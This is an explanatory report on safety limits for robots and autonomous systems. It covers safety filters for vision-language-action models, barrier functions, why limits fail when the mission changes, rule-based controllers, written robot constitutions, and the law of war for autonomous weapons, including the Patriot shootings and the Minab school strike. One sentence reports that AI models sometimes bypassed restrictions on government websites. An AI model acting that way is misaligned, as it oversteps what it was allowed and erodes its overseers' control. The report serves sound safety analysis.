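Vision-language-action models take in camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet" and output movements. The driving models described earlier that write out their reasoning are also of this type. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an image network and a language model, both trained on material from the internet, feed a component that produces the robot's commands. The whole model then learns by imitating recorded demonstrations. Most of this training contains no explicit safety rule.

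*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a filter to such a model without retraining it. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras measure its position. The software encloses the obstacle and the robot's hand in egg-shaped volumes, uses a measure of the gap between them as h, and applies the nearest-action rule with α set to 10.

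The tests used a simulated robot arm in 1,600 runs across 16 tabletop tasks, with an obstacle placed either next to the target or in the arm's path. The table compares a leading model, π0.5, with and without the filter.

| Group of tasks | Free of collisions, no filter | Free of collisions, filter | Task completed, no filter | Task completed, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
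| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Another model without a filter, OpenVLA-OFT, did worse than π0.5 on both counts. It completed 26.2 percent of its tasks.

A run could count as completed even if the arm hit something. Based on the figures for the four groups, between 36 and 66 percent of filtered runs were both completed and free of collisions. For the unfiltered model, the share was at most 17.1 percent, about half the lower figure. Safety and success rose together in three of the four groups because the unfiltered arm often knocked over an obstacle that then hid its target.

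The result was the opposite on the long tasks. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter could push the arm into positions that were rare in the training data, such as unusually high ones. The model then behaved erratically and failed to return to its task. They do not link this problem to the long tasks in particular, but it has more opportunities to occur during a long task. A filter that changes a network's actions also changes the inputs the network receives next, and so creates a distribution shift.

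They also prove that the hand will not hit the obstacle, provided the software has identified the obstacle correctly and the egg-shaped volume fully encloses it. Even so, 31 percent of runs had a collision. The researchers attribute most of these to perception errors, such as the vision-language model naming the wrong object or the software trimming away part of the right one. In other cases, a part of the arm that the filter did not cover may have hit something. The filter's calculation did not cause the collisions, and it took only 0.356 milliseconds per step.

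### ShieldVLA: training safety in

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, took the opposite approach and retrained the model, but without relying on an average cost. They give each moment a safety margin ℓ, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has broken a rule. A second network, the critic, learns to estimate the worst margin that lies ahead even if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. Leaving out a discount for later steps, this is

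V(s) = max over π of min over t of ℓ(sₜ)

Suppose a robot's margins over four steps are 3, 2, −1 and 4. The average of 2 looks safe, but the minimum is −1, so the critic should flag the danger.

At each training step, the model learns only from the task reward if the critic's estimate is above a threshold, and only from safety if it is below. The safety margins come from a vision-language model that scores each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The researchers calibrate those scores against whether anything unsafe happened in that run. After training, the robot runs without the critic or any filter.

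The tests compared ShieldVLA with the same models trained only for the task, with SafeVLA, which trains against an average cost, and with VisionCBF, which adds a barrier-function filter to a finished model. All the tests were simulations with 200 runs each. Each cell gives the success rate, which is the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation, followed by the average safety cost per run.

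| Task | Task reward only | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding obstacles | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.66 | 18%, 1.31 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Small wheeled robot indoors | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 38%, 12.1 | 54%, 6.90 |
| Household robot, finding a place | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 24%, 1.22 | 68%, 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching an object | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 18%, 6.34 | 49%, 5.50 |
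| Robot arm reaching past an obstacle | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 29%, 6.8 | 45%, 3.50 |

ShieldVLA had the highest success rate on every task, on average 13 points above SafeVLA. Its safety cost was on average 47 percent lower than SafeVLA's across these rows, compared with 57 percent in the paper's abstract. ShieldVLA clearly improves on limiting an average, but it is still far from safe. Even on the best task, nearly a third of runs ended in a violation or without reaching the goal.

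Tayal and Nambi then changed the scene's colours and its lighting without retraining. The next table shows the effect of changing both at once, again with success first and safety cost second.

| Task | SafeVLA, familiar | SafeVLA, changed | ShieldVLA, familiar | ShieldVLA, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wheeled robot | 34%, 14.6 | 30%, 22.7 | 54%, 6.9 | 51%, 10.7 |
| Household robot, finding a place | 59%, 1.82 | 56%, 3.27 | 68%, 1.44 | 70%, 0.77 |
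| Household robot, fetching | 34%, 8.98 | 30%, 12.66 | 49%, 5.50 | 45%, 7.18 |

ShieldVLA remained safer in every case. For the wheeled robot, however, the safety cost rose by 55 percent under both methods, so ShieldVLA kept its advantage but was no more resistant to the change. When the household robot had to find a place, its safety cost fell by almost half in the unfamiliar scenes. This improvement remains unexplained and can't be relied on elsewhere. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the critic becomes more cautious when images look strange, so that safety takes priority sooner. That can't be the reason, because the critic only guides training and there was no training in the changed scenes. The tests also changed only the appearance of the scenes, not the robots, obstacles or tasks.

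### The price of a limit

Caution can reduce task success. When the household robot had to find a place, VisionCBF had the lowest safety cost of all, 1.22, but succeeded in only 24 percent of runs, compared with 45 percent for the model with no safety training.

Even a small error rate can make a monitor a nuisance. If the drone's monitor checks for people ten times a second, it makes 12,000 checks in a 20-minute flight. With a false alarm on one check in 10,000, the drone would brake when no one is there about 1.2 times per flight. Its makers could require three alarms in a row, which would remove most isolated errors. But the two extra checks take 0.2 seconds, during which the drone travels 2 metres, so its stopping distance would grow from 15 metres to 17. Li and colleagues warn more generally that an overly slow safety check can make a correct decision useless.

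A permissive monitor has the opposite fault. Suppose it ignores doubtful detections and first reports a walker at 12 metres. The drone travels 5 metres before its brakes act, has 7 metres left to slow down, and hits the walker at about 5.5 m/s. No choice of α can prevent this, because the drone was already outside the safe set when the filter received the detection. If the makers can't rely on detecting walkers more than 12 metres away, they have to cap the drone's speed at about 8.7 m/s.

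In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) propose that a learned model rank possible actions by how risky and useful they appear, while a fixed check, specific to each robot, removes any that break a limit. The learned model can reorder the permitted actions but can't readmit a forbidden one. This restriction is sensible because even their improved model missed 14 percent of collisions in simulation. If no permitted action remains, the robot stops, tries to back up to its last good position, looks for a new plan, and then asks a person for help. Zhong, Liu and Wang want developers to publish how often each of these fallbacks happens, because a robot can achieve a low collision rate by rarely moving. Publishing these rates would also make it possible to test DARPA's complaint that frequent fallbacks stop a machine from doing its job.

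The fixed check also relies on assumptions. Zhong and colleagues exclude loads that nobody entered into the software, obstacles that bend and gaps in sensor coverage. The sensor gaps are the hardest to deal with. Unlike the F-16's system, a filter that protects people needs data on where they are, and that data often comes from another neural network. If that network uses the same camera as the one the filter guards, darkness can make both fail at once.

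Engineers can give the filter its own sensor, such as radar or a laser scanner, which measures the distance to solid objects without recognising them. This works well for a rule against hitting anything, but less well for a rule about staying ten metres from people, because a filter that can't tell a person from a tree has to keep the drone ten metres from both.

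## Why do added limits stop working when the mission or surroundings change?

The braking drone's filter computes h = D − (0.5v + v²/10) from two measurements, the distance D to an obstacle and the speed v. Its designers fixed everything else in advance, including the half-second delay and the braking rate of 5 m/s². They also assumed that the sensors would detect every obstacle in time, that obstacles were what the drone had to avoid, that braking was a safe response, and that avoiding a collision mattered more than finishing the task. A new mission can make any of these assumptions false even if the filter still works as designed.

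### What a limit takes for granted

Suppose the drone weighs 3 kg and its rotors can push backwards with a force of 15 newtons, which slows it at 15/3 = 5 m/s². It then picks up a 2 kg parcel. The same force now has to slow 5 kg, so the braking rate falls to 3 m/s². If the drone is flying at 10 m/s and the filter still brakes at 15 metres, the drone covers 5 metres before the brakes act and has 10 metres left. It hits the obstacle at

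√(10² − 2 × 3 × 10) = √40 ≈ 6.3 m/s

The loaded drone needs 5 + 10²/(2 × 3), or about 21.7 metres, to stop. At 20 metres the filter still computes a margin of 5 metres, although the drone can no longer stop in time. The mathematics of the control barrier function is still correct, but it assumes stronger braking than the loaded drone can achieve.

The software can correct this failure by estimating the drone's new mass just after the pickup and replacing v²/10 with v²/6. It can get this estimate from the thrust needed to hover, which equals the drone's weight.

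A change in what the sensors can detect is harder to fix. A depth camera that picks out trees from far away may not detect a power cable until the drone is close to it, so a drone that moves from orchards to power lines can start braking too late even if its stopping distance is accurate. In an underground mine, satellite signals don't reach the drone, so a filter that uses them to keep it inside a permitted area lacks the position data it needs.

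The list of hazards can change even when the machine and its surroundings stay the same. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that sweeps clutter across a table. In one task it must keep objects out of a certain region, and in the next it must collect them there. Measurements of the arm and the table don't show which task it is doing. According to the paper, most safety filters rely on a limit that is known beforehand and stays fixed during use. Tayal and Nambi had to write different hazard lists for different robots. The questions for their wheeled robot covered the nearest obstacle and the room to manoeuvre, and those for the household robot covered blind spots, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

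A change of mission can change whether a safety limit should take priority over the task. The rule "keep ten metres from people" protects walkers from a delivery drone. If the same drone has to drop a life jacket to a swimmer, obeying the rule may let the swimmer drown. Deleting the rule would also be wrong, because the rotors can still injure people. Somebody has to write a new rule, perhaps that the drone may hover three metres above the swimmer but must stay ten metres from everyone else. The detector then has to distinguish the swimmer from other people, which the old rule didn't require. Somebody also has to decide how much risk to the swimmer is acceptable, because measurements of weight, wind and distance can't settle that.

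### When the fallback becomes the hazard

Many drones that lose radio contact fly back to their take-off point and land. This fallback is sensible over farmland, but over a street festival the route back may cross a crowd, and people may be standing on the landing spot. The danger comes from the fallback itself, so a better estimate of the braking distance doesn't help. Hovering only postpones the problem until the battery runs down, and landing at once may bring the drone down on people.

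An instruction that sounds more sensible can fail in the same way. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* that a drone told to "land in a parking lot" may crash into people there.

Engineers therefore have to analyse a fallback as carefully as the behaviour it replaces. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines. After a failure such as loss of signal, the drone was supposed to retrace its path and land. The engineers treated the return flight itself as a hazard, because the drone could fly too close to a surface, hit equipment or, at worst, cause a fire or an explosion. They derived safety requirements for it and carried out a dependent failure analysis, which looks for a single cause that could disable both a function and its backup. For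 example, dust on a camera lens might trigger the return and also leave the drone unable to find its way.

### When limits conflict

Each control barrier function guarantees that the machine can always obey one limit. Two of them together carry no such guarantee. Imagine a drone between a fence it must not cross and a walker it must stay ten metres from, who is approaching at 1.5 m/s. Let h₁ be the distance to the walker minus ten metres, h₂ the distance to the fence and w the speed at which the drone backs away from the walker. With α at 1 per second, the two conditions are

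w ≥ 1.5 − h₁ and w ≤ h₂

When half a metre remains on each side, the limit for the walker requires the drone to back away from the walker at 1 m/s or faster, but the limit for the fence allows at most 0.5 m/s. The drone has not yet broken either limit, but no speed along this line satisfies both. It could climb instead, unless a third limit caps its height.

Moving hazards make such conflicts more likely because they shrink the space the fixed limits leave. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) includes a test in which a cart balancing a pole must follow a moving target while two obstacles close in on its permitted stretch of track.

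A common remedy lets the filter break the conditions by small amounts, s₁ and s₂, and minimises k₁s₁² + k₂s₂². In the example, the two amounts must add up to 0.5 m/s. If k₁ is nine times k₂, the best choice is s₁ = 0.05 and s₂ = 0.45, so the drone retreats at 0.95 m/s and mostly breaks the fence's limit. That is reasonable if an empty field lies beyond the fence, but reckless if a motorway does. The calculation always produces an answer, but it depends on weights that people choose with a particular fence in mind.

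### How much of the safety evidence survives

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* studies the doubts that can overturn a safety argument. This 2025 paper uses a safety case for small drones whose main claim is that the drone "can safely complete its intended mission in the specified environmental conditions". A new mission or new weather changes the claim itself, so engineers have to re-examine all the evidence beneath it. They don't have to repeat all of it. For the delivery drone, a reasonable division would be:

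| Evidence | Heavier parcel | Farmland to city | Rescue at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that the filter stops the drone | holds only if it assumed brakes this weak | holds | holds for obstacles |
| Braking measured in flight | repeat | holds in similar wind | holds in similar wind with the same load |
| Tests of the person detector | hold if the parcel doesn't block the camera | repeat | repeat with people in water |
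| Hazard analysis of the return home | repeat, since range falls and impacts are harder | repeat | repeat |
| Reasons for the ten-metre rule | review | review | replace |

Designers can make a proof easier to reuse by assuming the worst case from the start. A proof based on braking at 3 m/s² also covers an empty drone that can brake at 5 m/s², because stronger braking only shortens the stop. However, the empty drone then starts braking at 21.7 metres instead of 15. This approach works only for changes that someone foresaw and could quantify.

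Evidence about learned components carries over less well to new surroundings. The steering network was certified for fog and night on the highway, but for neither on the arterial road. SafeAdapt, a method by Anisimov and colleagues, suits a machine that alternates between jobs because the proof for the old task still holds after later training, but a rescue needs a new specification.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, a 2025 study of drone safety, warns that changing conditions can invalidate a safety case written at design time. It describes dynamic safety cases, which use data from operation to update the confidence in each claim. For example, if the loaded drone slowed at only 3 m/s² on a gentle test stop, the system could withdraw the braking claim and ground the drone. It could withdraw the claim that a landing site is empty only if something on board was checking for people there.

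### Making the limit an input

If engineers expect a limit to change, they can train a network to take it as an input. In the simplest version, the input is a cost budget, d in the earlier training formula, and the network is trained on many values of it. *CORMA* (2026) extends this to several budgets at once and investigates whether a policy can stay within combinations that were absent from its training data. Even the familiar version is hard. One of the paper's baselines imitated only safe recordings, yet it exceeded its budget on nine of ten simulated tasks. A budget also sets only how much of a listed harm to tolerate, so changing it cannot add a new kind of harm to the list.

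AnySafe is more flexible because the user supplies a picture of what must not happen, such as chocolates lying in one corner of a table. Networks convert that picture and the current camera view into lists of numbers, z_c and z. The filter then estimates V(z; z_c), the smallest difference between what lies ahead and the forbidden picture, assuming the robot avoids it as well as it can. The robot takes a proposed action if V would remain above a threshold afterward. Otherwise, an avoidance policy takes over. ShieldVLA's critic estimates a similar worst case, but for a limit fixed in training.

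In simulation, the avoidance policy steered a car from 250 starting positions that all allowed a safe path. It kept the car out of the forbidden zone in 92.4 percent of runs, compared with 90.8 percent for a filter built for one fixed zone. The difference is only four runs, so the policy's flexibility did not measurably reduce safety. A version that received exact positions instead of images reached 98.8 percent, which suggests that most of the remaining failures came from perception.

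Agrawal and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that swept chocolates under human control. They chose a forbidden region between two that fixed filters already covered. AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the three fixed filters did. However, the method can adapt only to images its model was trained on, so a user could move the forbidden corner of the table but could not rely on the filter to interpret a picture of a spilled chemical.

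Other filters adapt to measured conditions. Agrawal and colleagues cite work that computes safe sets in advance for a range of conditions and selects the right one during use, as well as filters that respond directly to laser-scanner readings. Adapting in this way suits the heavier parcel well. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) addresses the harder case, in which no sensor measures the change directly and the system has to infer it from how the machine moves. If a drone's extra weight becomes apparent only when it brakes for a wall, the system detects the change too late.

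### Written rules and learned perception

DARPA suspects that many of machine learning's weaknesses arise because networks cannot use background knowledge and treat related observations as unconnected. Its ANSR programme proposes a neuro-symbolic system, in which networks turn images into statements such as "a person is near garden bed 3" and a program applies written rules to those statements. When the mission changes, someone can edit a rule without retraining any network.

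*Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (Kimbrell, Tudor and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone controller of this kind, though it was not built as part of ANSR. In a simulated city, the controller inspected objects, looked for debris and trespassing vehicles, delivered a package and sprayed garden beds. One rule forbade spraying when people were too close. The controller reported the chain of rules behind each decision and took about a second to decide. A drone flying at 10 m/s covers ten metres in that time, so such rules are better suited to choosing the next task than to emergency braking.

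Kimbrell and colleagues describe the decisions as guaranteed to be correct, but the guarantee holds only if the rules and facts are correct. The simulator supplied true facts about the objects, so the decisions never depended on a detector that could miss a person. The rules can also be wrong. One example in the paper defines a place as unsafe if it is on fire and in a no-fly zone, because the comma between the two conditions means "and" in the programming language they use. A burning building outside any no-fly zone would therefore not count as unsafe. This mistake is easy to make, but a reader can find and correct it in a single line of code, which isn't possible with a neural network's million weights.

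Similar rules can choose a fallback. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026) uses learned perception to map the objects below a drone and their relations, then applies fixed rules to score possible landing sites. A language model helps draft the rules, and people check them before the flight. Moving the drone from farmland to a city would require revising the landing rules, but the scores would still depend on whether perception had detected a crowd below.

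ANSR has produced some encouraging results. In *NEUSIS*, Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated drone five minutes to find particular cars in a neighbourhood 500 metres square while staying out of keep-out zones. Neural networks recognised the cars, a probabilistic map recorded where they might be, and a conventional planner routed the drone around the zones. The system found 61.8 percent of the cars, compared with 29.6 percent for a standard detector and planner. Without the probabilistic map, it found 40.3 percent. These figures don't measure how well the drone avoided the zones, and the simulator gave the planner a true map of walls and trees.

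A system from SRI International, another ANSR team, combines networks, a language model and logical rules. In *Towards Scalable, Trustworthy, and Collaborative AI*, Jha reports that it was 93.1 percent accurate when half of each object was covered, compared with 79.2 percent for a plain image network. For bicycles, which made up about 1 percent of the objects, its accuracy was only 31.4 percent, though the plain network managed just 2.4 percent. Jha also names a lack of quantitative reasoning as a key limitation, which is a problem for rules about distances and speeds.

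*Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, from Vanderbilt University, another ANSR participant, acknowledges that the expected benefits "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". According to DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the programme planned to move from game-like simulations to a live reconnaissance exercise with no human control. That exercise would be a much stronger test than those behind the results above, which used simulators and prepared images. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) describes a newer DARPA programme on learning and reasoning as still exploratory.

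### Limits given in words

An operator can also give a general model its limits in plain English, and could, for example, tell the drone to approach the swimmer but nobody else. Two benchmarks from 2025 tested how well such instructions align a model's judgements with people's. Both used ordinary prompts and adversarial ones designed to provoke bad answers.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared 339 sets of rules, some written by people and some generated or amended by language models. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, the model agreed with people 84.3 percent of the time when given the best set, which a machine had merged and amended, and 51.2 percent of the time when given "No Rules", a one-line instruction used as a deliberately poor baseline. The best set has about 300,000 characters and may take too long to process while a robot is operating.

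However, longer instructions can make a model less likely to agree with people on adversarial prompts. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tested an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on dilemmas from science fiction. With Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as its instructions, the model agreed with people 85.2 percent of the time on ordinary prompts and 65.4 percent on adversarial ones. After a language model amended the laws ten times, agreement on ordinary prompts barely changed, but agreement on adversarial ones fell to 41.8 percent.

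Both benchmarks measured judgements, but a robot also has to act on them. Identifying a limit doesn't ensure compliance. According to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sometimes bypassed restrictions.

### Would a broadly trained model cope better?

Hand-written rules cover only the situations their writers anticipated. A ladder or a person alone is harmless to a robot walking past, but a person on a ladder could fall if the robot bumps into the ladder. The training data of a model trained on a large share of the internet probably includes many examples of this danger. Li and colleagues credit vision-language-action models with adapting to new objects and surroundings in ways that specialised robots did not for decades, but also list certified robustness among the field's open problems.

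The ladder example comes from Ganai and colleagues, whose FORTRESS system offers some of the most direct evidence for this view. During normal operation, a vision-language model looks for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs" and stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers, such as being near a human or high temperatures. FORTRESS then converts descriptions of the surroundings into lists of numbers and treats a place as unsafe if its description lies unusually close to one of those dangers. When a monitor raises an alarm, a conventional planner finds a path that reaches a stored place and avoids the unsafe areas. Because the slow models have already run, the drone doesn't have to wait several seconds for an answer.

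Ganai and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe descriptions caught and the share of safe ones accepted. FORTRESS scored 0.97 on invented scenes for boats, 0.90 on invented scenes for road vehicles and 0.90 on data from a real four-legged robot in a room under construction. Directly asking a general model whether the descriptions were safe gave at best 0.83, 0.86 and 0.87, respectively.

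Those scores use the best of three text-comparison models for each test, and a different model scored highest each time. The best model on the boat data scored only 0.73 on the robot data, and an engineer has to choose a model before the mission. Even the best model on the robot data missed 18 percent of the unsafe descriptions. The accuracy test did not include hand-written rules, so it does not show that general models beat them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

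*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a related method, AESOP, which compares the present situation with past experience and has a language model select a fallback. Such methods address assumptions about what counts as a hazard and where it is safe to go, which recalculation cannot repair, but they leave the physical assumptions in place. FORTRESS requires a working monitor and an accurate model of how the machine moves. It could direct the loaded delivery drone to an empty roof, but the drone could overshoot the roof if the software still contained the braking rate for a drone without cargo.

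## What changes when the system can kill?

Every rule for the delivery drone has been meant to keep people from getting hurt. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, and its purpose is often to hurt people. Engineers can't give such a weapon the rule "keep ten metres from people", or any other rule that treats everyone alike, because it has to attack some people and spare others who may be standing beside them. The law of war determines who belongs to each group.

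### What the law requires of an attack

The main text is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. Its rule of distinction allows armed forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rules on precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the target turns out not to be military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats the precautions as customary law that binds every state that uses weapons.

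All of these duties depend on context. A soldier firing from a ditch is a lawful target. If he runs out of ammunition, drops his rifle and raises his hands, the law protects him, even though his face, uniform and position haven't changed. If he then reaches for a grenade, he loses that protection. The law protects a farmer, by contrast, except while he takes a direct part in the fighting. The protocol also protects anyone whom the attacker should, in the circumstances, have recognised as surrendering, even if the attacker didn't notice.

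Even a network that recognised soldiers perfectly could not determine from that alone whether it was lawful to shoot one, because the soldier might be surrendering. A white cloth signalling surrender might cover a dozen pixels in an image from a high-flying drone. A proof that changing a dozen pixels never alters the network's answer would be reassuring for a stop sign, but here it would mean that the cloth could not affect the answer.

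### How much of the law could be a specification?

Some parts of these duties can be exact enough to check. The table gives possible versions and what each one misses.

| Duty | Exact version | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction between places | never strike within 500 metres of a listed school or hospital | schools that are not on the list |
| Distinction between objects | attack only radars that transmit on listed frequencies | a civilian radar on the same frequency |
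| Distinction between people | none is known for "surrendering" or "taking part in the fighting" | nearly everything |
| Proportionality | expected civilian deaths must not exceed a number set by the commander | whether the target is worth that number today |
| Verifying the target | require an image less than seven days old and a second source | whether more checking was feasible |
| Calling off the attack | abort if the detector reports a civilian | civilians whom the detector misses |

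Proportionality shows why the exact versions fall short. Software can estimate how many people a bomb would kill from its blast radius and the number of people nearby. But the permitted number depends on the military advantage, which has no unit of measurement. Destroying a bridge may be worth a great deal before an enemy column crosses it and very little afterwards. A commander can judge the advantage and set a limit for one target on one night. Engineers can then verify that the weapon respects that limit, but the limit is only as good as the commander's reasons and should expire when those reasons no longer apply.

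Existing autonomous weapons mostly avoid the hard rows of the table. Jensen cites the Israeli Harpy, which can circle for up to nine hours over an area chosen by a person and attacks enemy radars there. A radar is easy to specify as a target because it transmits. In 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker described a weapon with a much cruder rule: it kills everything it finds in a chosen area, without distinguishing lawful targets. Its reported use against Russian soldiers about two years earlier is still unproven. The rule is easy to state and verify, but an attack that follows it is lawful only if the area contains no civilians and nobody who is trying to surrender.

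Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asks how a system could learn these principles from labelled examples when the law is deliberately imprecise about the labels. Jensen answers that the rules prescribe an analysis but don't require a human to do it, so a machine that did it well enough would comply. That may be the right reading of the law, but an engineer would still need a way to check that a machine has done the analysis well, which was Venkatasubramanian's difficulty.

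### One network in two places

Even where the categories are clear, the share of a network's targets that are correct depends on how common real targets are, as well as on the network's accuracy in tests. Suppose a network sorts vehicles into military and civilian and is right 95 percent of the time on each kind. A town contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are military. On average, the network flags 9.5 of the military vehicles and 5 percent of the 990 civilian ones, or 49.5. Only about 16 percent of the 59 vehicles it flags are military.

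Now suppose the same network watches a stretch of front where 500 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. It flags 475 of them and 25 of the civilian ones, so 95 percent of its alarms are correct. The network is unchanged, but the context is not. In general,

share of alarms that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here s is the share of military vehicles that the network flags, f is the share of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake, and p is the share of all vehicles that are military. Developers can estimate s and f by testing the network. They can't estimate p that way, because it depends on the place and the day. If the army at the front retreats through and beyond the town, p can fall from one half to almost zero in an afternoon.

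For 95 percent of its alarms in the town to be correct, the network would have to mistake only about one civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a military one, instead of one in 20. By the 3/n rule, confirming such a low rate would require testing about 6,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake, in surroundings like those of the town. It is easier for commanders to raise p by restricting where and when the weapon may search. This is why limits on area and duration matter so much for autonomous weapons, and why such a limit can stop working when the people inside the area change.

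### What war takes away

The calculation assumes that s and f stay the same, but an enemy will try to change them. Suppose the soldiers near the town start to carry ammunition in ordinary pickup trucks. The network misses them, so its owners retrain it to flag pickups. If the town has 200 civilian pickups and the new network flags half of them instead of 5 percent, it raises 90 more false alarms and puts more of the farmers who drive those trucks in danger.

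Data are also scarce. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers could train a weapon on many landscapes but adjust and test it only in temperate Europe. The adjustments could make it perform worse in the tropics without anyone noticing. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) adds that uniforms and even legal definitions can change during a war, so a network can become outdated while its weights stay the same.

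Mistakes are also harder to count. When a driverless taxi injures someone, the victim or the police usually report it. A missile destroys much of the evidence about what it hit, and the attacker may have nobody on the ground to look. If the attacker records a dead farmer as a dead fighter, the mistake makes the weapon look more accurate and may enter its next training set as a correct example. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, said the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

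Under uncertainty, an autonomous car can usually brake and an autonomous weapon can usually hold its fire. Holding fire is a good fallback for a drone hunting vehicles behind enemy lines, but a poor one for a weapon that defends a ship. A missile that flies at 700 metres per second and first appears 35 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. Firing at an airliner by mistake would kill its passengers, and failing to fire at a missile could kill the crew, so neither firing nor holding fire is safe by default.

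Finally, munitions that carry the same network share its flaws, as cars with identical software do, whereas one soldier may panic at a checkpoint where another would wait. One correction can also repair every copy of the network, while an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one. But somebody has to discover the fault first, and in war that may take a long time.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

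Several of these problems occurred together during the American-led invasion of Iraq, long before weapons used deep learning. The Patriot air-defence system classified targets by rules that engineers had written. In March 2003 the software classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a Patriot battery shot the aircraft down, killing both crew. In April the system reported a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and Patriot missiles killed its pilot.

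British investigators concluded that the rules for recognising a radar-homing missile were too broad, that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,500 friendly flights to each missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to produce a false alarm eventually. A panel that advises the Pentagon later found that the system operated largely automatically, in a way suited to heavy missile attack, and that its crews had learned to trust it.

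The software's share of the blame is debatable, because a working identification signal or better communications might have saved the Tornado. The shootings show that written rules can be wrong even though anyone can read them, and that a trained crew may not correct the error in a minute, but they provide no evidence about neural networks.

### Does human approval help?

The most popular safeguard is to have a person approve each attack. Its value depends on what the person adds. In the town example, suppose reviewers examine each of the 59 alarms using separate evidence and correctly identify 95 percent of each kind of vehicle. They would approve about 9 of the military vehicles and 2.5 of the civilian ones, so 78 percent of the approved targets would be correct, up from 16 percent.

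Suppose that, because of automation bias, the human reviewers accept four out of five alarms without a real check. They approve 9.4 military vehicles and about 40 civilian ones, so only 19 percent of the approved targets are correct. If they check every alarm but use the same misleading picture that caused the network's errors, they may remove none of those errors. In each case, an official could truthfully report that a human approved every strike.

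American intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site. At that rate, one person working alone would have 3.6 seconds for each decision. Giving every decision ten minutes of one person's attention would take about 167 people reviewing at once. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators get to review targets is already "exceedingly small".

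Reviewers also need information that the machine did not have, or at least a chance to examine the original evidence themselves. A screen that shows a red box around a vehicle and the word "military" gives them the network's conclusion and little to test it against.

The last requirement is that reviewers have the power to reject the system's recommendations. In the town, good reviewers would reject about 48 of the 59 alarms, which a commander who has promised a thousand targets may see as obstruction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that people often defer to flawed recommendations when they are short of time or unsure of their authority to intervene. The default also matters, because a weapon that waits for permission is safer for civilians than one that fires unless somebody stops it, although only the second may be fast enough to intercept missiles.

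An armed force could test this by adding known civilian targets to the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. If the reviewers approve most of them, their review is not an effective check on the system.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 120 children. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), is a Bloomberg investigation that relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* describes plans to delay the inquiry's report, although the Pentagon said the investigation was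 continuing. The report was still unpublished on 26 November.

The error began in the main American targeting database, which still listed the school as a military facility. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that the site had separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted walls by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the database.

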